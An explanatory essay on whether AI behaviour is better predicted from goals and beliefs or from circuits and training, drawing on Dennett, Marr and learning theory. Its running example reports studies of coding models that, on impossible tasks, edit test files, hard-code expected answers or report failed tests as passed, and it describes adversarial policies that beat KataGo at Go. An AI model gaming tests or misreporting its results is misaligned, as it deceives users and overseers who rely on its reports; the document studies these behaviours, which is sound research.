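# Predicting AI behaviour from goals and beliefs, or from weights and training

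## Three ways to describe a trained network

Most current AI systems, including chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, not from rules that a programmer wrote down. People who want to predict what such a system will do can describe it at three levels. At the agent level, they describe its goals, beliefs and choices, much as they would describe a colleague's. At the circuit level, they describe the internal features and computations that turn its inputs into outputs. At the training level, they describe the numbers themselves, the data, and how training changes the numbers in response to the data. Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar choice about how to describe human beings, and some expected neuroscience to make talk of beliefs and desires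 unnecessary. Researchers now disagree about whether a theory of neural networks could make talk of an AI system's goals unnecessary.

### A model that edits the tests

Suppose a user asks a coding model to fix a bug and make the project's tests pass without modifying them. The tests are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. The model tries several fixes, but the tests keep failing. It then changes the failing check in the test file and reports success.

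*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on programming tests. It takes tasks from existing collections of programming problems and alters the tests so that no correct program can pass them. Where a function should return 2, for example, the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the model to put the written specification first, so any pass is a cheat. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 54% of the tasks based on real software projects when the tests contradicted each other, and 76% when a single test contradicted the specification. Some models wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the test file.

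The agent-level explanation of the edit is that the model wants the tests to pass, believes that no honest fix will make them pass, believes that editing the file will, and so edits it. An agent model is a specific set of goals and beliefs that someone attributes to a system in order to predict it. This one has some support in what models write while they work. After 23 failures on a hard problem, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that it could not produce a solution, needed something that passed, and might cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer.

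But a different agent model fits the same edit. On this account, the model wants to do what the user asked and mistakes the odd test for a typo. The two agent models predict different behaviour when the instructions get clearer, since a model that only wanted passing tests would have little reason to change what it does. On one set of self-contradictory tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only forbade modifying the tests, but 1% of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and report any flawed test. On the software-project tasks, letting it hand the problem back to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. So "it wants the tests to pass" is too crude a description of GPT-5. It may fit Claude Opus 4.1 better, since the option to hand the problem back had much less effect on that model.

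None of this needed any machine-learning vocabulary, which is a large part of the agent level's appeal. The other two descriptions do need some.

A network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to an output, so they differ with every input. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by nudging every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, over and over:

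$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. A *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, by which a system maps situations to actions. A language model's weights define its policy by giving a probability to each possible continuation of the text so far. *Reinforcement learning* lets the system act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and changes the weights to make actions that earned a high reward more probable. Developers usually train a language model to predict human-written text before applying reinforcement learning.

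For a circuit-level account, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for something inside the model that builds up before it cheats by editing a test file. They had models write short stories about ordinary jobs, such as tuning a piano or reconciling sales figures, that were going well or badly. No story involved cheating. They averaged the activations over each kind of story and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting pattern, or direction, task badness. Then they measured its strength while models worked on impossible tasks. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, compared with a rise of 0.2% in runs without cheating. The rise could accompany cheating without causing it, so they also subtracted some of the pattern while the model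 worked. On one task, cheating fell from 97% of runs to 39%.

This is only part of a circuit-level account. It identifies one influence on the edit but does not trace the computation from the failing test to the altered file. The evidence is also uneven, since the effective subtraction was about ten times as large as the natural rise, and in GPT-OSS-20B the pattern was as strong in honest failures as in cheating runs. A still larger subtraction stopped Qwen's cheating altogether, but it did so because the model began to report failed tests as passed.

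The training-level account starts before the model encounters the bug. Developers want coding models to write correct code, but they commonly train them by rewarding code that passes tests. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training on an imperfect reward reinforces a hack just as it would reinforce a real solution.

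In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed how the data and the reward can combine to produce our test-editing model. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the test in another, and the model can change both. They first trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, keeping every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that had passed by cheating. Then they applied reinforcement learning with passing as the reward. In the final evaluation, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on over 96% of puzzles by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama3.1-8B did not learn to cheat, even with the examples. Of eight models given reinforcement learning without the examples, six never learned to cheat, and one of the other two cheated by changing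 the puzzle's target to a number it could reach instead of editing the test. The contaminated examples seem to have taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat.

That account mentions no wants or beliefs, and it still supports predictions. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed two small models through reinforcement learning in a setting where the models could rewrite their own tests. Early on, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because the new tests still contained checks that their own code could not pass. They went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded on hard problems, and then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements. Wu and Tang guessed that the models returned to rewriting tests because honest attempts earned so little reward. When the researchers limited how many correct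 solutions could count towards each update, the models returned to rewriting tests sooner, as the guess implied.

These experiments concern different models, so they aren't competing explanations of one event. The three kinds of description can also be true of the same model. Reward changes weights, weights produce activations, and a rising pattern in the activations may be part of what an observer means by saying that the model has given up on an honest fix. The dispute is over which description to rely on for prediction, and whether a description in terms of goals and beliefs is worth keeping once the lower-level ones are good enough.

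### Stances and levels of analysis

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a distinction of this kind in 1971, with a chess-playing computer as his main example. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) defines the three stances. In the physical stance, we understand a system through the physical interactions of its parts. In the design stance, we understand it through what it is designed to accomplish, as when a traveller sets the alarm clock in a motel room and trusts it to ring. In the intentional stance, we describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. An opponent who assumes that the chess program wants to win, knows the position and will pick a good move is using the intentional stance, and will often predict the move without knowing anything about the program. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* describes the task of working out the same move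 from the machine's physical state as "prodigious - but possible in principle".

Agent-level prediction uses the intentional stance. For a network, the closest equivalent to the physical stance is doing the arithmetic on the weights, without modelling the transistors. The design stance fits less well because it assumes that a thing does what its makers intended, and that assumption fails for the test-editing model. Nobody designed the network's internal parts one by one either, so circuit-level researchers have to work out afterwards what an engineer would normally have in a blueprint.

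The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a different scheme, for describing how a brain or machine processes information. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four nearly independent levels. His later book *Vision* has three, the computational, algorithmic and hardware implementation levels (Penguin Random House). For a cash register, the computational level covers the fact that it adds prices and why addition is the right operation. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, and the implementation level covers the gears or chips that perform it. The computational level differs from the intentional stance because one can describe exactly what a cash register computes without attributing beliefs to it.

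### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, similarly divide the study of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, into a physics, a biology and a psychology. The physics is a mathematical theory of how networks change during training and what they end up computing, which they argue is starting to emerge. They call their version "learning mechanics"; the general name is learning theory. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the features and circuits of trained networks. It connects the physics to the psychology, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

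Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because networks are so open to inspection. Experimenters can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and they know the update rule because they wrote it. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, since the architecture, data and learning rule interact in ways that are hard to follow even when all of them are visible. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own, and they regard mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative.

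In a footnote, Simon and colleagues call their three fields roughly analogous to Marr's levels, with physics at the implementation level, biology at the algorithmic level and psychology at the level of what the system computes. The analogy is only rough because Marr's levels all describe a machine that already works, whereas learning mechanics is largely about how the machine came to be. Simon and colleagues also compare its role to that of evolution in biology, which may be the better analogy. Because learning mechanics studies training, it can also apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, which neither Marr's scheme nor a study of finished circuits is meant to do.

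### What replacement would mean

Which description lets people predict most accurately what a network will do in a situation nobody has tried it in? And could learning theory and mechanistic interpretability together become good enough that adding goals and beliefs would not improve any prediction?

Whether the agent level can be replaced depends on what "replace" means. In one sense it already can be, because the weights and the input fix the probability of every possible output. Anyone who has both, and a large enough computer, can get the model's behaviour by running it, and goals and beliefs could not add anything to that. But each run tests only one exact input, and the worry is usually about a range of situations that nobody can write out in advance. A model that does not exist yet cannot be run at all.

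The more demanding sense of replacement requires a theory that people can use. It would have to be short enough to reason with, cover loosely described situations such as "a long task that keeps failing", and give answers in terms people care about. People cannot tell from a list of probable next words whether the model is cheating. Sometimes outcomes alone are enough to identify cheating. Khalifa and colleagues count a run as cheating when the test reports success and the arithmetic is wrong, a definition that does not refer to goals.

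Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tried an office task in which the model could open a competitor's finished work, which counted as cheating. The instructions were ambiguous, and the model they tested, Gemma-4-31B, gave no clear sign of treating the file as off limits. Changing the task-badness pattern had affected Gemma's cheating on the impossible coding tasks, but it had no effect here. They interpret this to mean that the pattern drives cheating when the model knowingly chooses a forbidden solution. They needed an agent-level word, "knowingly", to explain a circuit-level result. That may be a temporary convenience or a sign that agent-level vocabulary will be hard to drop.

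Predicting behaviour is also different from explaining it. Someone who knows only that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of tasks can predict its rate on similar tasks fairly well but can't explain it. The task-badness pattern is part of the explanation for Qwen's cheating, since subtracting it changed how often Qwen cheated, but its level predicts individual cases poorly. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the pattern at some point reached the level at which cheating runs cheated. The rise within a run is a better predictor, but still not good enough to settle individual cases. A randomly chosen cheating run shows a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest one about 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It is easy to find a goal that explains an action after the fact, so agent-level stories count as predictions only if someone states the goal beforehand.

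The choice of description has practical consequences for researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Someone who relies on an agent model of the test-editing system will reword the instructions and offer it a way to give up. Someone working from its activations will watch for a rising pattern during long runs, and someone working from its training will clean the data and repair the reward. The choice also affects which research is worth doing. Work in agent foundations studies idealised agents mathematically, without assuming a particular architecture, and its results apply to real systems only to the extent that those systems behave like such agents. If capable systems do, a theorem about agents could apply to models that nobody has built. If they don't, or if theories of real networks predict them better, the effort is better spent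 studying real networks. Simon and colleagues, whose programme starts from the equations of training, think study at every level, including psychology, will probably be necessary.

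## How prediction from goals and beliefs works

People routinely predict each other's behaviour from goals and beliefs, mostly without noticing that they follow a procedure. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the procedure into four steps. First, the predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. Second, the predictor works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and third, which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the predictor predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

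### The four steps

These predictions depend mostly on how "ought" is interpreted, and Dennett gives rules for interpreting it. For beliefs, he assumes the system knows every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who has sat in a room for an hour knows where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, although she could have counted. False beliefs need a specific explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie from a trusted friend. For desires, he starts with familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. For rationality, he starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and revises downward as the evidence requires.

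One of his examples is a chess program that won't take a knight because doing so would cost it a rook. The human opponent, who has just left the knight undefended, could predict this as follows:

1. Treat the program as a rational chess player.
2. It receives the position and knows the rules. A rational player with that information would see that taking the knight loses a rook six moves later, so credit the program with that belief.
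3. It exists to win at chess, so credit it with wanting to win and, as a means, with wanting to keep its rook, which is normally worth more than a knight.
4. Taking the knight would frustrate that desire, so the program will play something else.

Suppose the opponent learns that the program looks only four moves ahead. She stops attributing the belief about the rook to it, keeps everything else the same, and predicts that it will take the knight. This is still an agent-level prediction, but it uses a fact about the program's design.

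The third step, working out what the system wants, is easy with a chess program because the rules of chess define winning. It is fairly easy with people too, since we want most of the same things. A trained network comes with no list of what it wants. A coding model's purpose suggests that it should want what its users want, but anyone who assumed this would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would not cheat on impossible tests.

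Language lets people express very specific desires. Without it, as Dennett points out, nobody could credit a diner with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But words can also force a speaker to be more precise than the desire was, as in his joke about a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. A chatbot's account of its own goals could likewise be more precise than the goals themselves, even if it were sincere.

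The procedure is also too easy to apply. Dennett correctly predicts that the lectern in his lecture room will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He disqualifies this example because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them gave us no new predictive power. A typical chess position, by contrast, has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and we can use the intentional strategy to find them. Researchers have since tried to turn this kind of comparison into numerical tests of agency.

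### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that someone with more knowledge and computing power might not need this strategy. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from physics alone, particle by particle, much as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would have no more need to attribute beliefs to people than to thermostats. Our having beliefs would then seem to be a fact about the limits of human observers and not about us.

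Dennett replies that such a Martian would still miss something objective. Suppose it predicts exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone. The broker could have placed the same order with countless other finger motions and words, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that one higher-level state can be built from many different lower-level ones. A Martian who doesn't see that all these motions are ways of ordering 500 shares has missed the pattern that determines what happens next.

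In his other example, an Earthling and a Martian compete to make predictions. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, repeats that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts from this that a car will pull up within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every relevant object, including a car that the husband must brake to avoid at an intersection five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling knows nothing about that car.

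Dennett's Martian never makes a wrong prediction. It could even discover which of the broker's motions matter by calculating what would have happened if he had dialled with his other hand or sent a letter, then sorting the results by their effect on the market. But once it had sorted enough of them, it would have a category for orders of 500 shares, however the broker places them, which is the pattern Dennett says it misses. Anyone with a network's weights starts in the Martian's position, without knowing which differences between inputs affect what the model does.

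### Counting bits

The Martian argument relies on the idea of a real pattern, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for one. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. This reverses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing shorter than the full list can reproduce it.

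His illustration is a set of small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also adds noise, so some dots come out the wrong colour. The noise varies by picture, from 1% of dots to 50%.

Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to send the rule for the bars, which should take a few dozen bits, and then the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1024$. With 1% noise there are about nine exceptions, so the list costs about 90 bits and the saving is large. With 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, the list costs 900 bits, and a plain list saves nothing. A better code for the exceptions does save something. If a share $p$ of the dots are wrong, information theory puts the average cost of recording which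 ones at no less than

$$900 \times \left[-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits.}$$

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Cost as a plain list of dots | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

So the bars are a real pattern even when a quarter of the dots break the rule. At 50% noise, using the rule no longer shortens the description of the picture, which looks like pure noise even though the same program printed it. Dennett concludes that the pattern is then not there in any useful sense.

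For many purposes, a description can leave out the exceptions. "Bars, with 25% noise" takes very few bits and lets someone guess the colour of a hidden dot correctly three times out of four. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires likewise describe people compactly and with a tolerable error rate.

A simple description can capture a real pattern even when a more accurate description exists. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each prediction. Brown claims that his pattern is the real one, not Jones's. Jones replies that he is getting at least as rich as Brown because he can make more bets at good odds. A circuit-level theory that explained some of an agent model's errors would be like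 Brown's method. Whether to switch to it would depend on how much errors matter and how much work each prediction takes.

The same trade-off appears when the lower-level theory is perfect, as Dennett shows with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. If two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off. The rule has no exceptions and the whole grid is visible, so an observer can predict every cell indefinitely. In principle, these cells could form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move by applying the rule would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly $10^{18}$ updates. Someone who knows that the cells are playing chess can look for a good move instead, though this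 prediction can fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine. In a footnote, Dennett grants that physical predictions override design predictions, which override intentional ones, but says that the lower-level predictions usually take too much computation.

### Forecasting the result but not the moves

Agent-level prediction can also, unusually, be more accurate about how a process ends than about the steps along the way. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their levels apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player, the best one he could find. His belief still has content because he expects Kasparov to win a game between them, though he has no idea which of the vast number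 of winning positions it will end in.

Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started, but he can't predict a single turn. To make this prediction, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive it. An ordinary shortcut in calculation differs because it also gives the steps in between. If a coin turns over once a minute, we can work out which face will show after a hundred minutes without going through them one by one, and we can do the same for any earlier minute.

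Readers discussing *Belief in Intelligence* brought up a pinball machine, whose ball bounces unpredictably but still ends up at the bottom. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out who wins. The reply is correct if the odds are the forecaster's own guesses. Yudkowsky's guesses are the same for Kasparov and his opponent, Mr. G, so simulating games from them would lead him to expect an even match. The reply is wrong if the odds are both players' true probabilities for every move in every position, because anyone could then simulate many games and count the wins. But Kasparov's true probabilities would amount to his policy, and anyone who had them could play as well as he does.

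The developers of an AI system do have its policy, but each run follows only one path from one starting point, whereas an outcome forecast covers all the starting points at once. The forecast also still holds if a road is closed, because the friend will find another route, while a simulation that left out the closure would be wrong from that point on. An outcome forecast can even apply to a system that nobody has built, if the forecaster knows what the system will want and how competent it will be. That is a lot to know about an unbuilt system. In chess, the rules define the player's goal, and Kasparov's public record showed how well he played.

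This kind of forecast leaves out how the model will reach its goal, which is sometimes what people care about. In the earlier example of the coding model whose user asked for passing tests, "the tests will pass" could be a good forecast, but it would be true whether the model fixed the bug or edited the test file.

### When the stronger player loses

Dennett doesn't expect the strategy to work everywhere, because nobody is perfectly rational and people forget things and get tired. Sometimes the question of what a person believes has no clear answer. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up, and it is unclear whether he really believed that rabbits were birds. People who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs are harder cases of the same kind. In those cases it makes sense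 to switch to the design stance and look at how the machinery works, as the chess opponent did when she learned how far ahead the program looked. The design stance also fails for an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behaviour can only be predicted from physics.

The best-documented breakdown in an AI system involved a program that was undamaged and, by ordinary standards, capable. Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov assumes that playing strength is roughly one quantity, so that a player who beats the best should also beat the weak. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a case where this assumption fails badly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo was then the strongest Go program available to the public. It combines a neural network with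 a search through possible continuations, and when it searches about 4,000 positions per move it is much stronger than the best humans. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at that setting, but it lost to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Extra search helped, but with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

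"KataGo wants to win and plays better than any human" is a good agent model for games against professionals. It also predicts that KataGo will beat a player who loses to amateurs, but the adversary is such a player and almost always beats KataGo. The attributed goal still looks right, but the rule for attributing beliefs leads to the wrong prediction. The ring is in plain view and its safety matters greatly to a player who wants to win, so the rule implies that KataGo knows the ring is in danger. An observer can repair the model by adding the false belief that such rings are safe, and the repaired model predicts well enough for a human to beat KataGo with it. But the observer had no reason to add that belief beforehand. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness by training an opponent against KataGo's network.

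KataGo remained vulnerable after one repair. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo at the 4,000-position setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was more practice on ring positions. A newly trained adversary still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, with KataGo searching about 65,000 positions per move. The second was an arms race, in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of its games against the last defender at the same amount of search.

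The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Another type of network might then be immune, so Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary using the same kind of trick. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself and may never face threats that it doesn't know how to make. As of that paper, none of the three defences had withstood newly trained attackers, although each made attacks require more resources.

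The lower levels did not clearly do better here. The convolutional-network explanation, which is a claim about how the machinery works, failed its test. Wang and colleagues also found a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network that respond differently to a ring and to an almost identical position without one. That is a useful clue to the weakness, but they found it after they knew what to look for. The objection to the agent model is narrower. Its excellent record against ordinary opponents was a poor guide out of distribution, which means in situations unlike those in training or testing. An opponent looking for such situations will tend to find them.

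### In what sense beliefs are real

Dennett holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that one can discern it only by adopting the intentional strategy and confirm it only by checking how well the strategy predicts. On this view, a system such as KataGo really believes something if and only if its most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Goal reductionists, who hold that goal-talk only classifies patterns of behaviour, can cite Dennett's point that anyone is free to take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett still calls himself a realist, though a mild one, because whoever takes the stance does not decide whether its predictions come true.

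The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a much stronger realism. He held that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an internal code, and that the patterns we see in behaviour are real only because those structures produce them. In 1981 Dennett thought some version of this code would probably turn out to exist, but he insisted that this was a separate empirical claim and that doubting it was no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour. By 1991 he offered a rival explanation, in which beliefs seem to have sharp boundaries largely because people express them in separate words.

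Dennett doesn't think that what goes on inside a person has to match the pattern in their behaviour, so he accepts that two different interpretations of one person can be equally good. He imagines that Jones and Brown have both predicted a woman called Ella successfully for a long time, but disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones has been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and neither can find a pattern in his own errors that would help him improve. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs. Fodor would say there is such a fact, and that it is in her brain.

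Two agent models of an AI system could be equally accurate on every test so far and still disagree about what the system would do in the one situation where failure would be a disaster. Dennett's mild realism allows that neither model gives the system's true goals. There would still be a fact about what the system will do, and he concedes that enough lower-level detail might reveal it in advance, but anyone who used that detail would no longer be taking the intentional stance.

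Some readers have taken Dennett for an anti-realist. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he wrote that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". Dennett was describing a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers, so the line is weak evidence of his own view, which he states more carefully in his two papers on the intentional strategy and real patterns.

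A view that ties belief so closely to predicting behaviour can also look like behaviourism, which explains what people do without appeal to inner states. A follower of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner would say that the intentional strategy works because beliefs and desires are shorthand for histories of reward. On this account, someone who wants ice cream has found eating it rewarding, and so now tends to do things that get him some. Dennett objects that even if this were all true, it would tell us very little about how the machinery inside the person regulates those tendencies.

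Dennett cares about a system's internal machinery because he thinks that rich, reliable predictability severely limits what the system can be like inside. A simple thermostat can "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device with a different sensor could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its state to rooms or heat. A thermostat that could also see people shivering, take advice, work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and shop around for fuel would need far more internal structure, and there would be far fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt. Dennett thinks that the thermostat and the person differ only in degree, but that the degree is enormous, and that by the time we reach people it makes sense to speak of an internal representation of the world.

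A training-level explanation of the test-editing model has the same form as the Skinnerian's explanation of the ice cream, since it traces the edit to rewards for passing tests. The same objection applies unless the explanation can also predict what those rewards produce inside the network and how the model will behave in a situation the rewards never covered.

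## How prediction from weights and training works

In a training-level prediction, the forecaster tries to work out what a particular training process will produce, and can start before the network exists. The process includes an architecture, which sets how many layers the network has and how they connect, as well as data, a loss and a learning rule such as gradient descent. It also includes starting weights, which developers usually choose at random, and settings such as the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in the update formula.

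Anyone with all of this could get the result by running the training, so a theory is useful only if it gives part of the result for less work or explains why the result came out as it did. It usually replaces the full dataset with a few statistics and follows a few summary quantities instead of billions of weights. Such a theory might predict the loss at each point in training, the order in which the network learns regularities in the data, or how similar the network's activations are for different inputs, whereas an agent-level prediction gives an action.

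Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to start from the definition of the training process and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. They also want it to eventually reduce trial and error in training, help people design datasets and give AI safety work a firmer base. They don't want it to describe everything, because a complete description would be as complex as the thing it describes. Their evidence that such a theory is emerging includes cases simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and regularities that recur across very different networks.

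### An exactly solvable case

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the whole course of learning for a very simple network. It takes in an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly:

$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$$

Here $x$ identifies the item, $W^1$ and $W^2$ are the weights of two layers, and $\hat{y}$ lists the predicted properties. The layers only multiply and add, which makes this a deep linear network. Ordinary networks also apply a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting negative activations to zero, and that step lets extra layers compute things that one layer can't. In a linear network, a single layer with weights $W^2W^1$ would give the same outputs, but two layers learn differently from one.

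Saxe and colleagues assume that training starts from very small random weights and takes small steps, and that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated. Under these assumptions, the only part of the data that affects learning is the table of which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into separate distinctions, each with a strength $s$.

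Their example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow. The two animals share four properties that plants lack, such as moving, and the two plants share four that animals lack, such as having roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. To find the strength of the distinction between animals and plants, give each animal a score of ½ and each plant −½, so that the squares of the scores add up to 1. Then, for each property, add up the scores of the items that have it. The shared animal properties get 1, the shared plant properties −1, the items' own properties ½ or −½, and growing gets 0. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squares:

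$$s = \sqrt{4 \times 1 + 4 \times 1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = 3$$

The same calculation for the canary against the salmon, with scores of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, gives a strength of 1, because everything the two animals share cancels out.

At the start of training, both distinctions are almost absent from the weights. Let $a$ be the strength that a distinction has in the network so far. Gradient descent changes it at the rate

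$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The factor $s-a$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ appears because the two layers depend on each other. A change in the first layer only helps to the extent that the second layer already passes that distinction on, and vice versa. So learning is very slow at first, speeds up as $a$ grows, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. If $a$ starts at $a_0$, the solution is

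$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Setting $a$ to half of $s$ and solving for the time gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the animal–plant distinction ($s=3$) reaches half strength at about $1.33\tau$. The canary–salmon distinction ($s=1$) gets there at about $3.45\tau$.

Partway through training, the network's answer to whether the salmon can fly is systematically too high. In the table, 1 means that an item can fly and 0 that it can't. Each answer is the sum of what each distinction contributes. One in four of the living things can fly, and one in two of the animals, so the broad distinctions raise the answer for every animal. Only the distinction between canary and salmon can lower it for the salmon, and the network learns that distinction late.

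| Time | Animal–plant distinction, share of full strength | Canary–salmon distinction, share of full strength | Answer for canary | Answer for salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 12% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| $2\tau$ | 98% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| $3\tau$ | 100% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Psychologists have long argued that children learn broad categories before finer ones. Children also sometimes assert things they can't have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues derive both patterns from the table of properties, the small starting weights and the learning rule, without mentioning beliefs. At $2\tau$, an observer could still say that the network believes salmon might fly, and predict its answers fairly well on that basis. But the observer would have to see some answers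 first, whereas the formula gives in advance when the mistake will appear and when it will go away.

The formula also predicts how the network will generalize a new fact. Suppose we teach the network that the canary has some new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that new output. Saxe and colleagues show that the network will extend the property to other items in proportion to how similar their hidden activations are to the canary's. In our example, the network at $1\tau$ rates the salmon at 0.98 and the oak at 0.46. At $2\tau$ the oak has fallen to 0.10, and by $6\tau$ the salmon has fallen to 0.54. Children also become more selective with age about which things they extend a new fact to.

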